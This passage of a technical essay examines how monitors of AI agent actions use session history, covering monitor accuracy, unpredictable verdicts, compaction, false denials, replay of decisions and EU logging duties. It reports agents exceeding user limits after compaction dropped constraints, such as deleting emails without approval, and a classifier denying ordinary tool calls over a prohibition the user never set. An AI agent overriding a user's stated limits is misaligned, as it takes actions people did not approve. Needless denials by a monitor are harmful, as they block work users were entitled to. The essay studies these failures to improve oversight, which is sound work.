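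Wang and colleagues score each model by its average F1 over the safe and unsafe classes. The best score was 80.3 on finished runs, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 64.4 on partial runs, from GPT-5.5. These two scores are not directly comparable, because about three quarters of the finished runs were harmful but only half of the partial ones. The published rates are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts, which avoid this problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they are:

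| | Finished runs | Partial runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs it recognised | 350 of 400 (88%) | 161 of 400 (40%) |
| Harmless runs it called unsafe | 33 of 136 (24%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |

The model recognised fewer than half as many harmful runs when it judged them at the first risky action as when it judged the finished runs. Some of the difference comes from hindsight, since a later complaint may be the first clear sign that an agent sent notes to the wrong person. The finished runs also contained more to find, because the team had put up to three risky steps into each one. The model may have raised fewer false alarms on partial runs because they gave it less to misjudge.

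A monitor's accuracy on finished runs is a poor guide to its accuracy on live actions. The extra text in a finished run comes after the decision, so the gap in accuracy between finished and partial runs doesn't show that a live monitor should read further back. Wang and colleagues point out that even their partial runs only approximate live use, because no monitor intervened in them.

Models also had difficulty identifying which step was at fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 59 at locating the risky steps, even with the whole run to read and credit for any answer within three steps of the right one. Trained people reached 90. This is a weakness for a monitor that has to judge a single action, because detecting that something is wrong in the session doesn't identify which action to deny.

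### Why no window length follows

The figure of five steps in the first of these experiments comes from one small model on short, generated runs, and the full history may have done just as well, so it is too little evidence for a practical rule. The window a monitor needs depends on how far apart the related events are, as it did in the older work on intrusion detection, and in test runs this short they could not be very far apart.

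A fixed window also selects records by age, but the experiments suggest that a record's usefulness depends more on its type. The user's request is usually the oldest record in the session and among the most useful, yet a five-step window soon drops it. Anthropic's classifier can keep a request from hours ago while ignoring tool output from a second ago.

Of the kinds of history tested so far, the evidence is strongest for including the user's instructions and approvals, and a running summary of earlier steps if the system has learned to use it properly. The agent's explanations of its own behaviour are the most likely to distract the monitor, but the evidence for this is a single comparison without published figures. Raw tool results could help or hurt accuracy, because they help to trace details but can also contain hostile instructions.

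The question a monitor is asked can affect its accuracy as much as the history it sees, as it did in the tests by Pramod and colleagues. A long session also doesn't always make a monitor worse. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, although the classifier needed almost no history to recognise the commands in that study as dangerous.

No published experiment has varied the length and the kind of history separately, on long real sessions, while holding the rate of false denials constant. An operator with stored sessions could come close by sending the same recorded action to the same monitor many times, each time with different parts of its history removed. Deciding which of those actions were really harmful would take the most work.

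## Why do history-dependent verdicts become hard to predict?

To predict a verdict, a person has to know both the monitor's rule and the part of the session history that the rule uses. Past verdicts alone can be a poor guide. In one test in *Agent Control Protocol*, a monitor called ACP received the same request 500 times. It allowed the first two, referred the next eight to a person, denied the next three and then blocked the remaining 487 because of the earlier denials. Someone who had seen only the first two verdicts would probably have expected the third request to be allowed, although all 500 verdicts could have been predicted from the rules and the number of earlier requests.

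The history in that test was simple because the agent did the same thing every time. In a real session, the verdict can also depend on events the user would not connect with the action.

### Activity in another context

ACP gives each proposed action a risk score. It allows an action that scores up to 39, denies one that scores 70 or more, and refers anything in between to a person. A money transfer involving a sensitive account starts at 50. An early version of ACP added 20 points if the agent had made more than ten requests in the past 60 seconds, whatever those requests were for.

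In Experiment 7, an agent read public data 11 times. Each read scored 0, and ACP allowed it. The agent then requested the transfer, which scored 70 instead of 50, so ACP denied it. Ten reads would not have raised the score. Experiment 8 repeated the test with a new version of ACP that keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, capability (such as "read data" or "transfer money") and resource.

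| What happened before the verdict | One count per agent | Separate count per context |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier requests | 50, refer | 50, refer |
| 11 reads of public data | 70, deny | 50, refer |
| Repeated requests in one context, 11 in all | 85, deny | 85, deny |

The separate counts removed the effect of the reads, and ACP still denied repeated requests within one context at the same point as before.

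The paper calls the denied transfer a false denial, but with an empty history ACP would have referred it to a person instead of allowing it. Because of the harmless reads, no person had the chance to approve it.

Both experiments used synthetic workloads with one scripted agent, so they show that this carry-over can happen but not how often it does. An agent that searches a folder could easily read 11 files in a minute, and its user would have little reason to expect this to affect a payment. According to the paper, separate counts need more storage and make ACP less able to detect abuse spread over several contexts. Experiment 8 tested repetition within one context only, so it doesn't measure how much detection the new version loses.

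After three denials, ACP blocks the agent for a while, and according to the paper, the block also covers kinds of work in which the agent has had no denials.

### What compaction adds and removes

In long sessions, compaction can change the history itself. When Claude Code compacts a session, it inserts a temporary instruction containing the words "Do NOT call any tools". According to a user report, issue 77158 in the anthropics/claude-code repository, auto mode's classifier apparently later treated these words as a standing limit set by the user and denied ordinary tool calls.

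The reporter saw this with both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, in long sessions that had reached the compaction limit. The blogger claudehowto (2026) summarised the issue in August in *Permission for this action was denied by the Claude Code auto mode* but could not establish which text the classifier had read as which rule, so the cause is unconfirmed. The explanation is plausible because the classifier is supposed to enforce a limit stated in conversation until the user lifts it. If the report is right, the classifier applied that policy to a sentence the user never wrote, so the user could not have predicted the denials.

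Compaction can also remove a limit that the user did set. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeys at first. The compacted summary then omits the instruction and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. A monitor that read the same summary would have no record of the limit either.

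*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how many user constraints were lost when 44 real sessions were compacted into summaries. Users had stated 269 constraints before compaction, and the summaries kept about 81% of them. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the constraints on what to build, but 35.9% of those on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. Constraints on what to leave alone matter most for monitoring, because they separate permitted actions from forbidden ones.

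Summaries did much worse on ConPACT, the test suite introduced in *Lost in Context Compaction*, keeping an average of only 17% of user constraints, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). ConPACT focuses on side constraints like the one about the emails, whereas over a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features to build. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but not all, since summaries of the real sessions kept about 63% even of the constraints on what to leave alone.

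How many rules a summary keeps also depends on which model writes it. In another test in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the agent's instructions contained three rules against cheating. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules at each compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

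*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents exceed their limits because the text is shortened or because the constraints are lost. Agents exceeded their limits in 87% of runs when the summary left out the constraints, and never when it kept them. So a user who wants to know whether "don't touch the billing folder" still applies needs to know whether the session has been compacted and, if so, whether the summary kept that instruction. In the ConPACT tests, extracting such constraints and storing them separately preserved most of them.

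Summaries can also make permissions look broader than they were. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, the condensed version of an agent's long-term memory kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on using it.

Even without compaction, the user and the monitor may be working from different records. If the agent looks up whether a code repository is public, the user can see the answer on the screen, but auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results. A user who assumes the classifier has this answer may predict the next verdict wrongly. The user can prevent this by stating the fact in a message, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains.

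### Timing and session boundaries

A user usually decides when to give an agent a task, but not when the agent will reach a particular step. Under AWS's share-sale rule, for example, an approval is valid for one hour, so it can expire if the agent's research between the approval and the sale is slow. To predict the verdict, the user would have to predict how long the agent will take.

Waiting can also lower the score. In the early version of ACP, a transfer 30 seconds after a burst of 11 reads scored 70, but after a little more than a minute the reads would no longer count and the score would return to 50. Whether waiting helps or hurts therefore depends on the rule, and a user who sees only "denied" can't tell which rule applies.

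When an agent runs several actions at once, small delays can change the order in which they enter the history. Suppose a rule requires an approval since the last edit. If an edit and an approval finish almost together, the verdict depends on which entered the history last. AWS can record, to the nanosecond, the time it used to order each request. An engineer can use this record to reconstruct the order afterwards, but could not have used it to predict the verdict.

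Session boundaries cause similar surprises, because they may not match what the user thinks of as one task, and the user has no reason to know where the recorded history stops. Under AWS's rules, session history does not carry across cloud accounts or regions. If a task passes through a component that the customer runs, that component must forward an identity token for the policies to keep working.

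### Irrelevant text that changes a verdict

A language model used as a monitor is imperfect at ignoring the parts of a long history that don't matter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models, which are language models that classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Each model judged 6,795 harmful requests, first with nothing added and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages did not change what the user was asking for, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

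The flip rate, or share of verdicts that changed, averaged 10.9% for requests and ranged from 3% to 24% across the five models. On average, 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of the harmful requests. About 90% of those changes were from correct to wrong, so out of every 100 harmful requests, it stopped detecting about 22 and began detecting about 2.

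When the models judged responses instead of requests, 5% to 15% of the verdicts flipped, 8.4% on average. Adding a single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding ten caused few more. Keeping the history short might therefore not make a monitor much more stable if the remaining text still includes something irrelevant.

The passages seem to have made the guard models more likely to return a "safe" verdict. On 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of verdicts flipped, and two thirds of those flips corrected a false alarm. These corrections improve accuracy but still make verdicts harder to predict, because a user whose request failed yesterday has no reason to expect it to succeed today with a Wikipedia article attached.

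A monitor's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked language models to judge recorded agent runs against a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning and asked again. Of the rewordings, moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed the most verdicts for three of the four models in the main test. A user who knows what the policy requires, but not how it is worded, may therefore predict some verdicts wrongly.

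Some of these changes may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Weng and colleagues measured this randomness by repeating identical prompts, and found that rewording still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model than the four in the main test, showed no extra flips from rewording, so stronger models may be more stable.

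She and her colleagues also tried telling the guard models to ignore the added passages. This reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five models that judged requests, a larger share of the remaining flips was harmful. Having GPT-oss-120B reason more lowered its flip rate by only 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for responses.

She et al. tested judgments of text, while Weng et al. changed the policy and left the agent's run as it was. Neither study added irrelevant steps to an agent's history and then measured the verdict on its next action, so flip rates for monitors of agent actions could be higher or lower than in these studies.

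### False denials over a long session

Even a small error rate makes a false denial likely when a monitor checks hundreds of actions. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the classifier wrongly denied 0.4% of real tool calls. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false denial is about 33% after 100 reviewed harmless actions and 86.5% (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰) after 500. A session of 500 such actions would contain two false denials on average. The user of a session that long can be fairly sure a false denial will happen but can't predict which action it will affect.

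Errors in one session are unlikely to be independent, because the verdicts share a history. If compaction leaves a false prohibition in the transcript, as the user report describes, the classifier may read it at every later check. A wrong confidentiality label affects every outside email for the rest of the session.

Suppose a false prohibition enters 1 session in 100 and makes the monitor deny 40% of harmless actions in that session, while all other sessions have no false denials. The average rate is still 0.01 × 40%, or 0.4%, but only 1% of sessions contain false denials, instead of 86.5%. An affected session of 500 actions would contain about 200 false denials if it ran to the end. Claude Code would usually stop it early, since three denials in a row would occur after about 24 checks on average.

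These two cases have the same average error rate, but users experience them very differently. If errors are independent, the chance of a false denial stays at 0.4% even after one has occurred. In the session with the false prohibition, the next harmless action has a 40% chance of denial. In that case, the operator should look for something wrong in the history instead of treating each denial as a separate mistake.

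Real sessions probably fall between these extremes. If independent errors and a shared false prohibition each contributed half of the 0.4% false-denial rate, about 64% of sessions with 500 reviewed actions would contain at least one false denial. Clustering would also make the 0.4% estimate less certain, because if most of the roughly 40 false denials among 10,000 calls came from a few sessions, the sample would contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

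Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll-software company, included a denial by the classifier, whether right or wrong. If the classifier wrongly denied 0.4% of actions and these errors were independent, false denials alone would produce that share in sessions of only about 26 reviewed actions. Gusto's sessions may be short, its error rate may be lower, or its errors may be clustered. We can't tell which without the number of reviewed actions per session.

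A user may also face denials that the error rate does not include. Anthropic says Claude Code denies an action when the classifier returns no usable answer, for example because the software can't interpret the response.

### Refusals that the user can work out in advance

Database researchers studied a similar problem long before AI agents. Some databases answer questions about groups, such as totals and averages, but must not reveal any individual value. Two harmless answers can reveal a private value when combined, so a program called an auditor checks each new question against the earlier ones and may refuse to answer. The auditor is a history-dependent monitor, and its refusals can themselves reveal private data.

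Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* presents an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Suppose a database holds the profits of three shops in thousands of dollars, with losses as negative numbers. Nobody is allowed to learn the exact profit of any one shop. A user asks for the total, and the database answers 15. The user then asks for the highest of the three profits.

If the answer were 9, or any other number above 5, the user still wouldn't know which shop had earned it or exactly what the others had earned. But if the answer were 5, all three profits would have to be 5, because three numbers no greater than 5 can't otherwise total 15. An auditor that looks at the data would therefore refuse only in that case. A user who knows how the auditor works could then infer from a refusal that every shop earned exactly 5, which is the information the refusal was supposed to protect.

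*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed solving this with a simulatable auditor, which decides using only what the user already knows: the new question, the earlier questions and their answers. In this example, the auditor considers every set of profits that totals 15. For at least one of these sets (5, 5 and 5), the new answer would be revealing, so the auditor refuses whatever the real profits are.

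| Real profits | Auditor that looks at the data | Simulatable auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Refuses, which reveals all three | Refuses |
| 2, 4, 9 | Answers 9 | Refuses |
| −3, 8, 10 | Answers 10 | Refuses |

The user can do the same calculation before asking, and so can predict the refusal. The refusal reveals nothing new because the simulatable auditor would have refused for any profits that total 15. But it refuses in every case, although answering would have been safe in all but one.

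*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes an auditor that works out what each refusal reveals and takes that into account in later decisions.

For an AI agent's monitor, the simulatable form would be

v = g(a, k)

where k is the part of the history that the affected person already knows. The monitor with the confidentiality label does not have this form for an employee who can't see which pages the agent opens. Its denials can also reveal information. If the agent opens a customer's confidential record only when that customer has a special limit, a denied email tells the employee that there is one.

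A simulatable rule could depend on whether the employee gives the agent access to confidential records at the start of the session. The monitor would deny every outside email in sessions with access, whether or not the agent opened a record. The employee could predict these denials before the agent began, and they would not reveal what the agent had read.

The simulatable rule could deny many more emails than the label would. In the earlier example, the agent sent 100 emails, five of them after reading a confidential record. If each email came from a separate session, and employees gave the agent access in 30 of those sessions, including the five, the simulatable rule would deny 30 emails, 25 of them harmless, while the label would deny only the five. If the agent had access in every session, the simulatable rule would deny all 100, as would a history-blind check that forbids outside email.

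Knowing k is also not enough if the user can't calculate g. The rule about access is quick to apply, but to predict a language model's verdict, the user might have to run the same model with the same instructions and text. Even then, the flip rates above suggest that a small difference in the text could change the verdict.

An operator can avoid the extra denials by telling the user more instead of limiting the monitor's information. For example, the agent's software could show a notice as soon as the session receives a confidentiality label, so that an employee who is watching could predict that outside emails will fail. But the notice would reveal that the agent has read something confidential, and it wouldn't help an employee who isn't watching.

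## Can a past verdict be reproduced?

An employee who could not have predicted a denial may still want to check whether the monitor applied its own rule. The most direct way is to run the decision again. If the monitor uses session history, this requires more than a copy of the action and the session log.

### Five inputs

We can write a verdict as

v = F(a, h, r, m, ε)

Here a is the action, h is the history or state as the monitor received it, r is the version of the rule, m is the version of the model and its prompt (if the monitor uses a model), and ε is random or numerical variation. In the earlier notation f(a, h), r, m and ε were held fixed. To reproduce a verdict months later, somebody has to set all three to what they were originally.

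The text of a command may not be enough to identify the action. In the example from Tether, an agent runs the same upload command twice, but the file changes in between. The operator therefore also has to store the file's contents, or at least a fingerprint of them.

The history the monitor received can also differ from the session log. Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer each receive only part of the log, and compaction may have shortened that part. A replay needs the text the monitor received and the results of any lookups, such as whether a code repository was public, because those results may have changed since. Kaptein and colleagues count the agent's identity and the organisation's shared state among a policy's inputs, and both can change within a day.

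A monitor's rules and model can change as well. Anthropic has changed both the model and the inputs of auto mode's classifier since its launch, so rerunning an action it denied early on would test a different monitor. Providers can also withdraw hosted models. Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro as judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

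### What the monitor knew at the time

Fraud teams encountered the problem with h long ago. Suppose a bank allows a payment to a shop on 1 March. The shop has received 200 earlier payments, none of them disputed. By June, customers have disputed 40 of the 200. If the bank then replays the decision using its current database, the shop's dispute rate is 20% instead of zero, and the replay probably ends in a denial. The original verdict looks like a mistake, although the bank could not have known about the disputes.

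The standard solution is to store two times for each fact: when the event happened and when the system learned of it. A replay of a decision made at time t uses only

h(t) = all events that the system had recorded by time t

The time the monitor received an event also matters when events arrive late. If an agent opened a confidential record at 10:05:00 but the monitor didn't receive that event until 10:05:03, the monitor couldn't have used it in a verdict at 10:05:01. A replay that sorts events only by when they happened would include the read and return a different verdict.

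Google's Zanzibar, which checks access permissions for Google Drive, YouTube and other services, faces a related problem because permissions and documents keep changing and some servers hold older copies than others. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then adds a private paragraph. A check that combined the old list with the new text would let Bob read it. Zanzibar gives every permission a timestamp and evaluates the whole check as of one moment. A token saved with each version of the document ensures that the check includes every permission change made before that version.

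A monitor for agents could do the same with approvals, confidentiality labels and staff roles, and save the timestamp with the verdict. A replay could then read those records as they stood at that time. This works only while the old versions exist, and Zanzibar deletes them after a set period.

### Event logs and chained hashes

An operator can also store the events and recompute the state. In an append-only log, the software adds new entries at the end and never edits old ones. If u is the rule for updating the state, then

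sₙ = u(sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where eₙ is the nth event and sₙ is the state after it. For the email rule, u is the earlier table of transitions, which changes "clean" to "exposed" at the first confidential read. Anyone with the log and u can recompute the state and compare the result with the one that the monitor used. A mismatch means that an event is missing or that the software has a bug.

Each log entry has to include the facts as they stood at the time, such as the label on a record that was read. If the log contains only "read record C-77" and an administrator reclassifies C-77 as public the next day, the recomputed state is "clean" and the denial seems unfounded.

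A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly edit it. Chained hashes make edits visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

The plus sign means the two are joined end to end. If somebody changes "confidential" to "public" in the third entry, its recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored hash breaks the match at the fourth entry, and so on to the end.

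An owner with full control could recompute the entire chain, so someone outside, such as a customer or an auditor, must regularly receive the latest hash. *Agent Control Protocol* (ACP) adds a digital signature to the entry it writes for each decision, and another institution can check the signature with a published key.

Neither technique proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If someone marked the customer record confidential by mistake, the chain preserves the mistake. It also omits any actions that never reached the monitor.

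### Why a model can change its answer at temperature zero

With a rule engine, the first three inputs determine the verdict. A language model's verdict also depends on the last two, and ε is the harder one to control. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly they choose each one. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output.

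In practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced most of the problem to server load. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding because the number it is added to is so large. A model computes a great many sums. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up each sum. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy afternoon than at night. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

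The company gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A monitor's wording can change without changing its verdict. A monitor that answers with one word changes its verdict only if "allow" and "deny" are nearly equally likely. A monitor that reasons first can diverge at more points in its text, although most of the divergent texts may still reach the same verdict.

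Ayyagari had four models each judge which of two answers to a question was better, ten times per comparison, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. On one standard set of questions, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9%. The rate was about 40% among comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that it gave the same verdict all ten times on about 88% of comparisons.

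Flip rates across the four judges ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7%. All four ran on one cloud platform, so some of this range may come from how the platform serves each model. These judges compared written answers, and nobody has published the same measurement for monitors of agent actions. A monitor might flip less often because most actions are clearly harmless. Its verdicts on close cases would still be the least stable, and those are probably the ones people will dispute.

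In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50%.

### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang's developers, who make a popular program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

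The slowdown can be much greater on large systems. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a server using the rewritten calculations could produce up to 74% fewer tokens. Their alternative keeps the fast calculations but always runs them at the same size, filling empty places in the batch with padding. In one test, a single step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the rewritten calculations and 32.6 with padding.

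An operator might want repeatable answers from the monitor but not from the agent. If the two share a server, this can still slow every request on it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower calculations and output fell by 56%. Its method therefore checks only the requests that need repeatable answers, and redoes them where necessary.

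To reproduce a verdict, the server needs to be in repeatable mode when it first gives the verdict as well as during the replay. If the mode is on only for the replay, the reruns will agree with each other but might differ from the original verdict. Servers also often save their calculations for the start of a long text and reuse them, which suits a monitor that rereads a growing transcript. *Vosti* (2026) points out that, besides the arithmetic, this saved work and the scheduling of requests must leave the result unchanged.

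Even then, Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software, with the model split across chips in the same way. An operator that replaces its chips before an appeal may no longer be able to reproduce the verdict exactly.

### A decision record for the denied email

Suppose the monitor with the single confidentiality label denies the email about the customer's limit. A record like this invented one would be enough to rerun the decision:

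| Field | Stored value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | D-4817, 10:06:12 on 1 December 2026 | Identifies the verdict and fixes the time for any lookup |
| Session and agent | Session S-209, support agent version 12, working for employee E-31 | Connects the verdict to the right history and permissions |
| Action | Send email: exact recipient, subject and text, no attachments | Fixes a |
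| State before the action | "Exposed" | Fixes h |
| Source of the state | Event 3: read record C-77, labelled confidential at 10:05:40 | Lets a reviewer check h |
| Rule | Outside-email rule, version 4, with a hash of its code | Fixes r |
| Model and prompt | None | Would fix m |
| Random and numerical settings | None | Would limit ε |
| Verdict and reason | Deny: confidential read earlier in session | The result to compare with the replay |
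| Effect | Email not sent, agent notified | Shows what followed from the verdict |
| Hashes | Previous entry's and this entry's | Reveal later changes |

A replay has to start from the state before the action. ACP judges a request before adding it to the history, whereas the count in AWS's temporal policies includes the current request. Suppose a rule denies a refund if the session already contains three refunds. The third refund should pass because the count is two, but a replay that starts from the state after it would count three and deny it.

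If the monitor is a language model, the record needs the full text the model received instead of a one-word state, along with the exact model version, the instructions, the temperature and any random seed. An alias such as "latest" isn't enough, because the provider can point it at another model. If the monitor works in two stages, as auto mode's classifier does, the operator should keep the raw answers from both.

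Raw answers also show formatting failures. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, the software could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. If the monitor then denies the action, as Claude Code does, a record containing only "deny" would not show that the cause was an unreadable reply.

A record built for replay contains more than most people need to understand why an action was denied, and choosing which events to show them is a separate problem.

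### A replay test

To test reproducibility, the operator takes N logged decisions and puts each stored input through the monitor n times. The test must not carry out the action or repeat any lookup. If mᵢ of the n reruns match the logged verdict for decision i, then

replay agreement = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) ÷ (N × n)

If a reviewer reruns four decisions ten times each and gets the original verdict 10, 10, 10 and 6 times, the overall match rate is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%. The separate counts are more useful than the average because they show that only the fourth verdict is in doubt.

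For a rule engine, a rerun should match the original verdicts 100% of the time, so one rerun is enough. Even one mismatch in 10,000 means the record is incomplete or the software has a bug. ACP is built for exact replay. Its decision function is deterministic and gets state through a separate interface instead of storing it. The project publishes 73 signed test cases that others can use to check a copy of the software.

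A model can give different verdicts on the same action from one run to the next. If it denies an action in 90% of runs, the chance that a rerun matches the original verdict is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, because the original verdict could also have gone either way. Even ten matches in ten reruns don't rule out frequent disagreement, since a monitor that gives the other verdict 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of matching ten times in a row. It takes about 100 matches in 100 reruns to lower that 26% to 3%, at the same 5% chance. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for published rankings of models, but someone contesting one verdict would need many more.

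The pattern of mismatches helps locate the cause. If the ten reruns split six to four, the model is unstable on this input. If all ten return "allow" but the log records "deny", something the verdict depends on has probably changed, such as the model behind a hosted service. When Weng and colleagues increased their reruns from three to six, they repeated the three-run test at the same time so that any silent update by the provider would affect both. An operator could watch for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of old cases every week and looking for sudden shifts in the verdicts.

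High agreement can come from the fact that monitors allow nearly everything. A monitor that ignored its input and allowed 99% of actions at random would agree with itself about 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) therefore reports Fleiss' kappa as well as plain agreement. Kappa is

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If P is 99% and Pₑ is 98.02%, κ is only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simpler safeguard is to report denials separately. The random monitor would repeat only 1% of its own.

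Many monitors combine a model with fixed rules. If the monitor stores the model's answer, as Kaptein and colleagues propose, the rules can be replayed exactly. An exact replay shows that the rules were applied correctly, but the model still needs a separate statistical test. Replay can't show that a verdict was right, because a monitor that denies every action would also reproduce its verdicts every time.

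### Storage and privacy

A longer history takes more storage. Suppose a session has 200 checked actions and each adds 2 kilobytes of text. An operator who saves the full transcript with every verdict stores 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) kilobytes, or about 40 megabytes. Saving the log once and recording its length at each verdict takes about 400 kilobytes. If a model compacts the history by summarising it, the operator also has to save each summary, because the model may write something different if it summarises the same text again.

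Privacy is the harder problem. A full transcript of the email session contains the confidential customer record, so a log meant to help protect that record also copies it. A log of states contains much less, but it can still do harm because the denied email contains the customer's limit and the label shows that somebody's record was opened.

One compromise is to keep the states and rule versions longer than the text. After the text is deleted, a reviewer can still confirm that the state "exposed" plus an outside email gives "deny", but can't check whether the agent really opened a confidential record. If the monitor was a model that read the whole transcript, its verdict can't be reproduced once the text is deleted.

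Nobody may alter old entries in a chained log, so to allow deletion, the operator can keep the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. Someone could still recover a short deleted text by hashing guesses, such as "The limit is 1,000 dollars" and "The limit is 2,000 dollars", until one matched. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the operator deletes that value along with the text.

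### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets some minimum duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that helps decide which employees to promote would normally count as high-risk, while an agent that emails account limits probably would not.

The law reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications. They must also cover events relevant to monitoring by the provider (the company that supplies the system) after sale and by the deployer (the organisation that uses it) during use. The law lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance.

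Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs when they control them, and paragraph 6 of *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

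None of this applies yet. Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, expected the rules for high-risk systems to take effect that August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them without changing the wording of the three articles:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as decisions on promotion | 2 December 2027 |
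| Systems in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Some products will have lighter duties or none. The amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which the three articles do not directly apply. For other products, the European Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 where existing product law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

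The three articles require traceability, but not that anyone be able to rerun a decision. A non-binding guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, comes closer to describing the record a rerun would need. Its list of common log fields includes the model's version and settings, the input data and its source, and the output. Technical standards may eventually settle the details, but Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final.

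A company could therefore keep every required log for six months and still be unable to reproduce a verdict from the second month if the provider has withdrawn the model that made it.

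## Can a history-dependent verdict be explained?

Rerunning a stored decision can confirm a denial, but it doesn't tell the employee why the monitor denied the email. An operator can explain the denial in three ways, all of which draw on the stored decision record. Under the single confidentiality label, the explanations might look like this:

| Kind of explanation | Example | Where it comes from |
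|---|---|---|
| Rule and triggering events | "The outside-email rule applied because event 3 was a read of confidential record C-77." | The rule and the recorded history |
| Counterfactual | "Without event 3, the monitor would have allowed the email." | A rerun with event 3 removed |
| Written rationale | "This email appears to share private customer information." | Text written by a language model |

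The operator of a rule engine can explain a verdict exactly by citing the rule and events that determined it. When a language model judges a transcript, there is often no single rule to cite, so the operator has to rely on counterfactuals or on the model's own explanation.

The explanations can also disagree. If the agent had read two confidential records, it would be true that event 3 triggered the rule, but false that the monitor would have allowed the email without event 3.

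### Which past events were enough?

A set of past events is sufficient if the monitor returns the same verdict when its history contains only those events. It is a smallest sufficient set if dropping any event from it would change the verdict.

Suppose a monitor gives each record sensitivity points and denies an outside email if the records read in the session total 10 points or more. An agent with the six-event history below asks to send an outside email, and the monitor denies it because the total is 20. To find a smallest sufficient set, a reviewer deletes one event and reruns the monitor. The reviewer leaves the event out if the verdict is still "deny" and puts it back if the verdict changes to "allow", then repeats this with the next event.

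| Event | Points | Deleting oldest first | Deleting newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
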